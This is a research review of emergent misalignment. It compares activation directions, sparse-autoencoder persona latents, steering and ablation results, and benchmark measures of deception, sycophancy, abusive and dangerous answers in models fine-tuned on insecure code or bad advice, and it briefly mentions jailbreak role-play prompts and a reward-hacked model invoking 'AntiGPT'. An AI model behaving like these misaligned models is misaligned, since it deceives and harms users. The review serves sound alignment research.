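Each selected set reduced misalignment more than any of its ten random sets did, without making the answers less coherent. The effect was weakest for the medical model, where the 95% interval for the advantage over random heads ran from 2 to 20 percentage points. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on only 144 answers to nine prompts.

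Only three of the five heads in each set were common to all the models, so the table does not give the effect of the shared heads alone. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads by moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measuring how strongly the second model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads, so some components are interchangeable between models trained on different advice datasets. However, all three models started from the same weights, and none had trained on code.

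### Overlap before any harmful training

Harmful fine-tunes of one model might produce the same direction because they all use something the model already contains. One candidate is Nadaf's subspaces for a reckless speaker, which come from a Qwen model before any harmful training. The words were the same under both descriptions of the speaker, so any difference in activations had to come from the description.

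The six pairs of domains had an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times chance, and ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545, so code overlapped with the advice domains about as much as they overlapped with each other. The combined rank-8 core captured between 89% (code) and 94% (sports) of each domain's subspace. Some capture was inevitable because Nadaf built the core from these same subspaces. A core built the same way from four unrelated rank-4 subspaces would capture 50% of each on average. The core lay mostly outside the corresponding core for writing style, and about 90% of it lay outside the one for topic.

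This is good evidence that the model represents a reckless speaker in a similar way across subjects, but it doesn't show that harmful fine-tuning uses that representation. Nadaf's strongest evidence for that is that removing the subspace during training prevented misalignment and adding it to the original model produced misalignment.

Nadaf also compared the training shifts of three published models, which other researchers had fine-tuned on Turner's three datasets. Their agreement was 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes to the model. Random changes are a weak baseline, though, because any two rounds of training on question-and-answer data may have effects in common. In a separate measurement by Nadaf, fine-tuning on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless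 data raised it by 115, which suggests that the common effects are large. A comparison with harmless fine-tunes would show how much of the 0.90 is specific to harm.

Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on harmful data is like putting a model into an evil role. They measured how far each of 2,000 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 across four models. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average was −0.08, but the correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo, where the instructed model showed the same pattern as the fine-tuned one, to +0.69 in Gemma. The finding also concerns which questions draw harmful answers, so a fine-tuned model could still use the same direction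 as an instructed one, but on different questions.

### Insecure code

The clearest evidence against a single direction comes from comparing advice with code. Li and colleagues extracted answer directions from fine-tunes of Olmo and of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fine-tuning datasets covered medical advice, financial advice, insecure code and unpopular tastes, with the assistant expressing, for example, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The tastes dataset contains nothing harmful but still causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote the medical and taste datasets as programming tasks in which a short function returns the original answer as text.

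| Model | Pair of training datasets | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical and tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical rewritten as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical and tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

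Noisy estimates cannot plausibly explain the gap between cosines of 0.77 and −0.04. Even if the medical direction were estimated perfectly, the code direction would need a reliability of about 0.0025 for noise to shrink a true cosine of 0.8 to 0.04.

The ablation results support the same conclusion. The medical Olmo model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Projecting out its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but projecting out the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that the code direction did not remove misalignment from their medical model, though the rate stayed about the same instead of rising.

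The increase to 15.28% is more surprising than no improvement would be, because the code direction is nearly perpendicular to the medical one, and deleting it should leave most of the medical direction intact. The increase may arise because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code. As Drake and Eberstadt raised the rank of their code fine-tunes from 1 to 64, the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12%. If aligned answers are code more often than misaligned ones are, the direction extracted from the code model's answers will partly separate prose from code. Removing it from a medical model could then disturb something other than misalignment. Extracting the direction from prose answers only would test this explanation, and projecting out random directions of the same size would show whether the increase is specific to the code direction.

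Even without an explanation for the increase, the result rules out the simplest version of the convergence claim, that the medical and code models have the same answer direction. If they did, projecting out either model's direction would have had the same effect.

### Four datasets compared after whitening

Drake and Eberstadt found little agreement even between advice datasets. After whitening the space, they compared answer directions for insecure code and for each of Turner's three datasets in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The six cosines ranged from 0.03, for code and financial advice, to 0.27, for code and medical advice. All were above the level they found for directions unrelated to misalignment, but far below the seed-to-seed ceiling of 0.75 to 0.84.

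That ceiling comes only from code models, and Drake and Eberstadt had to use different training methods for different datasets. They took the code direction from a LoRA model, because updating all the weights on insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment at this model size. They took the three advice directions from models in which they had updated all the weights. The highest cosine was between the code and medical advice directions, which came from different training methods. If the training method had determined the geometry, the three advice directions should have resembled each other most.

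Changing the starting model also changed the direction considerably. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned both the raw pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The misalignment directions from the two had a cosine of about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after. The whitened cosine between the code and medical-advice directions was 0.27, nearly as high as that between the two versions of one model. The low values in the four-way comparison therefore look less dramatic when compared with the effect of changing the starting model than with the effect of changing the random seed.

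Whether a model moves along a given direction can depend on the training method as well as the dataset. With LoRA, training on insecure code moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights on the same data, the activations moved slightly away from it (cosine −0.10).

### Misalignment from harmless training data

The most extreme separation appears in work on a different phenomenon. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that are appropriate in their own setting but harmful in another. Models trained to recommend choosing animals by sex for breeding began to favour one gender in questions about people at work. Models trained to encourage researchers to keep and share data gave similar advice about the private data of app users. Training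 on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, made some models more reckless about human safety.

In the gender dataset, misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, depending on the model. The directions for the three behaviours were nearly perpendicular. Steering the original models along them produced coherent misaligned answers more often than steering along a random vector, so the directions had some causal effect.

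Bakman and colleagues conclude that there is no single "evilness" vector across their datasets. This is a fair reading of their results, but it does not refute Soligo and colleagues, because the training data and the resulting behaviour differ. None of the training answers was harmful in context, and the misalignment was narrow, with the fine-tuned models giving misaligned answers at most 2% of the time on the open questions that Betley and colleagues used. Bakman and colleagues also extracted each direction from questions about its own domain, whereas the emergent misalignment studies generally put the same questions to every model. Favouring men for a job and keeping user data without permission are different acts, and a model could easily learn one without the other. The experiment shows that behaviours a judge labels "misaligned" can have little in common inside the model.

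### Changes during training

Some researchers have looked for a sign of convergence during training, such as a sudden change in the weights when a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a sign is reliable by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on risky advice again.

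To detect changes in the direction of training, Rao and colleagues took the weight vector of a rank-1 LoRA adapter at one training step, five steps earlier and five steps later. They subtracted the middle vector from the other two and calculated the cosine between the results. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction completely. In the first phase, the weights turned sharply at around step 200. They made no such turn in the later phases, although about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to make misalignment fall steeply. Rao and colleagues conclude that these signatures do not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

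Rao and colleagues also found that a model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again after the safe phase depended on a difference in answer length. The safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Answer length could also distort comparisons of answer directions.

Nadaf objects that Rao and colleagues gave no baseline for the cosines between training steps and did not intervene on what they measured. They also measured the path of the weights within one run, whereas the convergence claim is about activations in finished models. Two runs could take quite different paths to the same direction. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on a sharp turn as a warning sign, but it does not help settle the dispute over medical advice and code.

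### Does the format of the data explain the disagreement?

Li and colleagues think that directions agree when the training datasets have a similar format. Their Qwen comparisons come close to a controlled test of this. The cosine was 0.80 between the directions for medical advice and odd tastes, which share a conversational format but differ in content. It was 0.46 between medical advice and a rewritten version with the same content in a different format, and −0.12 when both content and format differed. Both factors mattered, but format mattered more. The rewritten datasets also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

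A simple argument suggests why format should affect how training spreads. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW. The output for that input then changes by

hΔW

so two prompts with similar activations h receive similar shifts. Bakman and colleagues offer this as an intuition, since a real network has many layers and is not linear. A question such as "How can I make money quickly?" resembles a request for medical advice more than it resembles a half-finished program, so training on medical advice should shift it more.

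*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports the pattern that this argument predicts. Zhang and colleagues measured activations on prompts alone, before and after fine-tuning. Activations on training prompts and evaluation prompts shifted in similar directions, and at the last token of the prompt the shifts were more alike where the two sets of activations had overlapped beforehand. The researchers could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the later answers were, using activations recorded before harmful training. These results support an account in which misalignment spreads by similarity to the training data, but they are weaker evidence on whether misaligned answers, once they occur, have a common direction.

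A shared format is also not enough to make the directions match. The three context-confusion datasets of Bakman and colleagues all consist of prose questions and answers, yet their directions were nearly perpendicular. Hunter found the same separation between medical and financial advice. If format were decisive, code should have been the outlier in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, but it had the largest overlap with medical advice.

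### Does the choice of metric explain it?

Whitening explains part of the disagreement over advice datasets. In Drake and Eberstadt's results, it lowered the similarity between the financial and sports advice directions from 0.57 to 0.04. But even without whitening, 0.57 is below the values Soligo and colleagues reported, so the rest of the gap must come from the models, the training or the choice of answers.

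The metric cannot explain why Li and colleagues found so little overlap between medical advice and code, because they used ordinary cosines, as Soligo and colleagues did. It might explain why Drake and Eberstadt found more overlap for that pair than for any other. Suppose that misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by (1, 1) in a medical model and (1, −1) in a code model, where the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents format, with prose positive and code negative. The ordinary cosine is 0 because the shared harm and opposite formats cancel. If the standard deviation is 1 for harm and 2 for format, whitening turns the vectors into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine rises to 0.6.

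So the two results could both be true of one model. The published numbers don't show whether they are, because Li and colleagues measured this pair in Olmo without whitening, while Drake and Eberstadt reported it in Qwen with whitening. Calculating both cosines on the same pair of models would show whether the metric explains the difference.

### One shared core with separate branches

Drake and Eberstadt describe their four directions as a partly shared subspace, in which each dataset has a largely separate direction and some pairs overlap more than others. A simpler version of this idea makes predictions that their numbers can test. Suppose all the directions contain one common core, and everything else in each direction is perpendicular to the core and to the other directions. If sᵢ is the cosine between direction i and the core, then

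cos(i, j) = sᵢsⱼ

The four unknown values of s follow from four of the measured cosines, which leaves two cosines to check.

| Pair | Whitened cosine | Prediction from one core |
|---|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 | used for the fit |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 | used for the fit |
| Code and sports | 0.11 | used for the fit |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 | used for the fit |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 | 0.05 |
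| Code and financial | 0.03 | 0.13 |

One prediction is close and the other is too high by 0.10. That error may not matter much, because the cosine between code and medical advice varied from 0.18 to 0.30 when Drake and Eberstadt retrained the code model with other seeds. A single core is therefore compatible with their data, but projecting it out would remove only about 30% of the squared length of the code direction, 25% of the medical direction, 6% of the financial direction and 4% of the sports direction.

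The same model does not fit the Olmo results of Li and colleagues. The medical and financial directions have a cosine of 0.77, and the financial and code directions have a cosine of 0.18. Since no direction can have a cosine above 1 with the core, the model implies a cosine of at least 0.77 × 0.18, or 0.14, between the medical and code directions. The measured average was −0.04. Even with the lowest values at any layer, 0.73 and 0.09, the model implies a cosine of at least 0.07, but the measured cosine never rose above 0.02.

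In Olmo, then, the directions for medical and financial advice share a component that the direction for insecure code mostly lacks. The financial advice and code directions share a different component, which the medical direction either lacks or contains with the opposite sign. Averaging the directions from many advice models would recover what they have in common but could miss most of what makes the code model misaligned.

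## Persona features found inside misaligned models

The medical and financial mean-difference directions have a cosine similarity of 0.77, but this doesn't show what their shared part represents. A sparse autoencoder can help, because researchers can read the texts that activate each latent. Wang and colleagues used one on GPT-4o and found ten latents that could each make the model misaligned. The strongest latent responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Depending on the test, these results could count as evidence of one representation of misalignment or ten.

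### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues call their method model diffing. It uses the same sparse autoencoder for the original and the fine-tuned model, so each latent stands for the same direction in both. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pretraining data, and then took four steps:

1. They ran both models on their 44 test prompts and computed how much the average activation z̄ of each latent k had changed: Δₖ = z̄ₖ(fine-tuned) − z̄ₖ(original).
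2. They ranked the 2.1 million latents by this change, averaged over nine models fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents at a fixed strength. For those that caused the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents, which also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.
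4. They interpreted the ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

The third step is needed because an increase can be a side effect of fine-tuning. Nine latents increased more than #10, and none of them is among the final ten.

The autoencoder was trained before the harmful fine-tuning, so the method can show existing latents becoming more or less active but would miss a representation that fine-tuning had created. The method also depends on prompts already known to draw misaligned answers. When Wang and colleagues ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the most important ones were still in the top 100. They did not establish whether the steering step could work without the test prompts, which a search for unknown misbehaviour would require.

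### One toxic persona among ten latents

Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain.

Six of the other nine latents involve sarcasm or something close to it. Latent #89 responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 to satire in reported speech and #55 to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat data, all three are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Three latents more loosely related to sarcasm respond to descriptions of what not to do, to understatement and to scathing reviews. The last three respond to fiction or first-person narration.

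The latents also differ in the behaviour they cause. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with latent #31 produced factual errors.

Latent #10 perfectly distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones in these experiments, as its average activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all the training domains. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, its activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while their test didn't show misalignment until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Its activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% on the misalignment test.

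This is easier than detecting a harmful answer. The classifier averages over prompts and compares a model with its own earlier version, so it sorts training runs rather than monitoring a conversation. Wang and colleagues also ranked and selected the latents using some of the same models they later separated with latent #10. A stricter test would fix the latent and a threshold in advance, then apply them to new datasets.

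The results support one dominant latent in that #10 steers misalignment most strongly and a single number computed from it sorts the models. But the ten latents are distinct, with directions that are more similar to each other than those of random latents but clearly not identical. Different data also activate them in different proportions. Obviously wrong advice activates #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice activates #249, the understatement latent. Steering with a single latent never quite reproduced the misbehavior of any fine-tuned model.

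### Latents that fall

Wang and colleagues selected latents that became more active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour instead studied the 1,000 latents, out of about 2 million, whose activity fell most. Steering towards several of them repaired misaligned models. Most of the ten strongest relate to answering questions, explaining or giving advice. Others respond to sad news, official quotations and formal documents.

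Latent #-1, whose activation fell most, was also the most effective for reversing misalignment. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while steering with the other nine made answers less coherent. Dupré la Tour calls it the assistant persona latent. In pretraining text, it activates on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it activates most strongly on the token just before the assistant's reply, where it is the most active of all the latents.

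Many of the latents that were best at repairing misaligned models had only a limited ability to corrupt the original model when Dupré la Tour subtracted them. But the toxic and sarcastic latents caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted.

A single axis from good to evil would not easily produce this asymmetry. On such an axis, the assistant latent would point toward good, so adding it to a misaligned model would repair the model. Subtracting it from an aligned model would move that model toward evil, as adding the toxic persona does, and should make it misaligned.

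Dupré la Tour found that many of the latents that were best at repairing the misaligned model were not among the best at corrupting the sound one. A single axis with a threshold could explain why some latents repair without corrupting, but it doesn't explain this mismatch. Suppose the sound model is at 0, the misaligned model is at 3, and harmful answers begin at 2. A latent that shifts a model by 1.5 can then repair the misaligned model but can't corrupt the sound one. However, the size of the shift would determine everything a latent can do, so the best repairers should also be the best corrupters.

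Two separate quantities explain the results more naturally. Let p be the drive towards harm and a the protection against it, with negative values of a counting as zero:

harm = max(0, p − a)

If the sound model has a harmful drive of p = 0 and protection of a = 1, removing the protection does nothing because there is no drive to hold back, but raising p by 2 corrupts the model. If the misaligned model has p = 2 and a = 0, either raising a by 2 or lowering p by 2 repairs it. Consistent with this, when Dupré la Tour steered away from the assistant latent, GPT-5 described the answers as creative, abstract and whimsical rather than evil.

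Drake and Eberstadt found that in Qwen, movement back towards the pretrained model was nearly perpendicular to movement along the misalignment direction. Only movement along the misalignment direction was specific to emergent misalignment.

The evidence for two quantities is incomplete because Dupré la Tour used the same steering strength for all the latents. Steering more strongly away from the assistant latents might make the model misaligned, or it might make the model incoherent first.

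### The same search in open models

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen began similar work before they learned of OpenAI's, and published it as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. For each model, they selected ten latents that seemed relevant to misalignment and had directions similar to the shift caused by fine-tuning. These included latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and supremacist language in Llama, and for sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains in Qwen.

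No single latent resembled the whole shift. The highest cosine similarity with the shift was 0.134 in Llama and 0.141 in Qwen, so the best match covered about 2% of the shift's squared length. If the ten directions in each model were perpendicular, they would together cover 11% in Llama and 9% in Qwen. Much of the remainder may be unrelated to harm, since fine-tuning on any medical data changes a model. In Llama, the ten latents' activations also rose in a model trained on good advice, though less. When Arditi and Chen set all ten to zero, misalignment fell considerably but did not disappear.

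Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a larger replication in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with a model trained on good answers in the same domain, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. For each misaligned model, they chose 25 to 39 of the latents that changed most, based on descriptions that suggested a connection with misalignment or safety, and steered with each one.

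| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Gemma 3 comes closest to having one dominant latent. Its strongest latent responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like the toxic persona in GPT-4o. In Gemma 2, by contrast, three latents exceeded 30% misalignment. On the same prompt, one produced megalomaniac declarations, another strict rules about gender, and the third calls for mass mobilisation.

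The descriptions helped to identify causal latents. Latents picked at random from the same group with large changes caused coherent misalignment at an average rate of at most 0.2% across the three models tested, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. However, the size of a latent's change did not predict how well it steered the model. Three of the four effective Llama latents were also on Arditi and Chen's list, but Vetter and colleagues used the same dictionary, so the overlap is weak evidence that another autoencoder would find those latents. Dictionary size can also change which latents exist.

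Vetter and colleagues found further evidence against a single axis. The latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in misaligned versions of those models, but latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning often did. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment in the medical Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%, and one for statements about being an assistant reduced it in the medical Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%.

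In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected latents that could both cause and reverse misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad financial advice. When they penalised changes in those latents during fine-tuning on six domains, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Latents found in one domain therefore affect misalignment in others, although misalignment returned when training continued for much longer.

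### Misalignment from overlapping features

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that several latents could rise together simply because their directions overlap. Training on a narrow task strengthens the features it uses and, to some extent, neighbouring features too. Nadaf explains that, on this account, features are neighbours because they occurred together in the pretraining text.

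A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose fine-tuning adds ηw₁ to an activation, where w₁ is the unit direction of a feature for bad medical advice and η is the size of the change. The reading along the unit direction w₂ of a toxic feature then rises by

η(w₁ · w₂)

When the directions for the toxic feature and the trained feature have a cosine of 0.2, the toxic feature rises a fifth as much as the trained one, even though no training example was toxic. Many harmful features could rise this way, each in proportion to its overlap with the trained feature, without the model representing a character.

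According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues found that how close features are to each other predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. This supports the spillover account but does not show that spillover is the cause. Nadaf notes that Minegishi and colleagues offered their derivation as an intuition and did not measure gradients, which determine how training changes a model. They also assumed that the original and fine-tuned models share one dictionary of features.

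The control model of Betley and colleagues is harder to explain by spillover. It was trained on the same insecure code, but users openly requested the code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code's features had the same neighbouring features in both cases, so spillover can explain the difference only if the user's request changes which features training strengthens.

### The persona explanation

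The control result follows more directly from an account based on character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without saying so is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious elsewhere.

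In Bayesian terms, for a prompt x and an answer y,

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a malicious persona starts with a probability of 1% and would supply insecure code unasked 90% of the time, while an honest one would do so 10% of the time. After one training example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of the malicious persona rises to 8%, after two to 45% and after three to 88%. If the user asks for insecure code and both personas would comply equally often, the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning does not perform this exact calculation, but it illustrates how identical code can have different effects depending on whether the user asked for it.

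The explanation does not require a single direction of evil, because the same wrong answer is evidence for a malicious, sarcastic or incompetent Assistant, so several persona latents should become more active together. It also explains the difference between datasets, since absurd advice suggests a joking Assistant more strongly than subtly wrong advice does. Marks and colleagues also cite Runjin Chen and colleagues, who broke an "evil" direction down into latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

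Reasoning models offer some direct evidence. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. After this training, the reasoning the model wrote before answering referred more often to alternative identities, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT", a name from a well-known jailbreak.

To test where the personas come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these documents caused little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The rate reached 10.4% when Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material, and few of its answers were incoherent. With questions and answers based on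 random documents, misalignment reached only 4.0% at the same learning rate.

One interpretation is that fine-tuning links an existing persona to the assistant's role, which training on text about villains would not do. But the edited web texts were also a poor match for the format chat models use, and Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effect of this mismatch from that of model-written phrasing.

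Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. They also warn that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find persona latents more often than other causes of misbehaviour.

### Misbehaviour that fades with distance

Li and colleagues object that a model with a generally evil persona should be evil everywhere. They found instead that a fine-tuned model's answers become less harmful as prompts get further from the training data in activation space. On 822 prompts that could plausibly elicit a harmful answer, the mean rank correlation between harmfulness and distance was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

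Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest, so distance probably predicts individual answers less well than the correlation suggests. For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers. The insecure code dataset did not show that pattern, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole effect.

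On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlation was much less consistent when Li and colleagues instead instructed the original models to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers:

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
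| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is generalisation from particular training data and not a switch to an evil persona.

One reply from defenders of the persona explanation is that every column measures distance from the insecure-code data, but the instructed models never trained on it, so there was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on that distance. A fairer test of the eight examples would measure distance from those examples. Still, the table shows that the trend in the fine-tuned models isn't just a property of the prompts, except perhaps in Olmo, where instruction alone produced the trend.

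A persona can also be active in some contexts and not in others. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, whereas training on code is mainly evidence of how the Assistant behaves in situations like coding. On this view, a prompt's distance from the training data determines whether the persona appears, and the model then behaves as that persona would. Researchers could test this by measuring the toxic persona latent in the fine-tuned models. If the view is right, the latent should be less active on prompts further from the training data, and distance should help little in predicting harm once the latent's activation is known.

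Drake and Eberstadt combine the two ideas differently, arguing that a harmful persona is a shortcut that reduces errors on the training data. They argue that a model learns this shortcut when the data are far from its usual behaviour and the training method has little capacity. This would explain why training on insecure code made only 0.3% of answers misaligned when they updated all the weights, compared with 3.4% when they used a low-rank adapter. With enough capacity, the model apparently learned the coding task without the shortcut.

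Li and colleagues also found that when they added random tokens to the end of questions, which barely changed the meaning, the harmfulness scores for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. This is harder to explain with the persona account, since a stable character should not depend so much on meaningless text. Marks and colleagues discuss similar cases, in which nonsense strings defeat a model's safeguards, and suggest that such inputs exploit faults in how the model portrays the Assistant. They may be right, but the persona account is hard to refute if results that conflict with it can be attributed to faulty portrayal. The random tokens are also a problem for the simple distance account, since distance hardly predicted their effects.

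### Collapse of the persona model

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, which Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call persona-model collapse. They asked four models to answer a moral values questionnaire while playing 100 different people, and repeated each question ten times. In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%. Each character's repeated answers also became less consistent, and across the four models the measure of consistency fell by 75% on average.

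Fine-tuning in general caused much of this. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and reduced consistency across the models by 60%. The harmful data made both effects larger in every model.

Costa and Vicente then looked inside Qwen3-235B for a corresponding change. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the differences between characters:

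PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th independent direction. PR is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. PR depends only on the differences between characters, so moving every character the same amount towards evil would not change it.

At the final layer, PR fell 10.5% from the original model to the insecure-code model, about 7 percentage points more than it fell in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The effect is small and comes from one training run per dataset, but steering every character along a single direction could not produce it.

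Costa and Vicente note that the toxic persona latent might reflect either a harmful character the model has selected or a failure to keep its characters coherent. Their questionnaire gives some evidence against selection alone. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when told to play a toxic character, while the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. To separate the two processes, they propose fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to preserve its original role-play answers. If the Assistant still became harmful, that would show that a model can select a harmful character while keeping its characters coherent.

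## Whether harmful behaviours rise and fall together

If one internal cause, such as a toxic persona, drives many kinds of harm, fine-tuning that strengthens it should make a model more deceptive, more abusive and more dangerous at the same time. Researchers can test this using only the model's answers, so the results provide evidence separate from the work on activations. The usual misalignment rate can't show whether these behaviours increase together because it combines every kind of harm into one number.

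### Eight behaviours measured separately

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) split that number into scores for eight behaviours, using a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of thirteen datasets, including insecure code, wrong answers to maths problems and bad advice in several fields. They then tested the 104 fine-tuned models for the eight behaviours, using about 400 prompts and a separate scoring guide for each. Two AI judges from different companies scored every answer.

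A model trained on insecure code will write malware more readily, but this is not emergent misalignment, so Domingues and colleagues dropped test prompts on the same subject as the training data. They also trained a control for each fine-tuned model on harmless answers, with exactly the same prompts for twelve of the thirteen datasets.

Behaviours that are already common have less room to increase, so EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left:

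Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 60% to 80% gives Δ = 0.5, as does a rise from 0% to 50%. This scaling matters most for deception, because the original models already answered 40% to 70% of the deception prompts deceptively.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift in controls | Correlation with overall shift | Judges' agreement with a human |
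|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

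(The last column averages Cohen's kappa for the two judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.)

All eight behaviours became more common on average after harmful training, and hardly any did in the controls. The cause must be mainly the content of the training answers, since fine-tuning on the same prompts with harmless answers did not have this effect. The result also counts against eight unrelated dispositions, because training on one subject would not then be expected to increase all of them. However, the increases varied widely, and the shift for deception was ten times the shift for help with weapons.

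### What a single rate captures

Domingues and colleagues also put the eight open questions from Betley and colleagues to all 104 models. The resulting misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. The correlation was 0.90 with a longer set of 56 questions. The usual misalignment rate is therefore a good guide to how much fine-tuning has changed a model overall.

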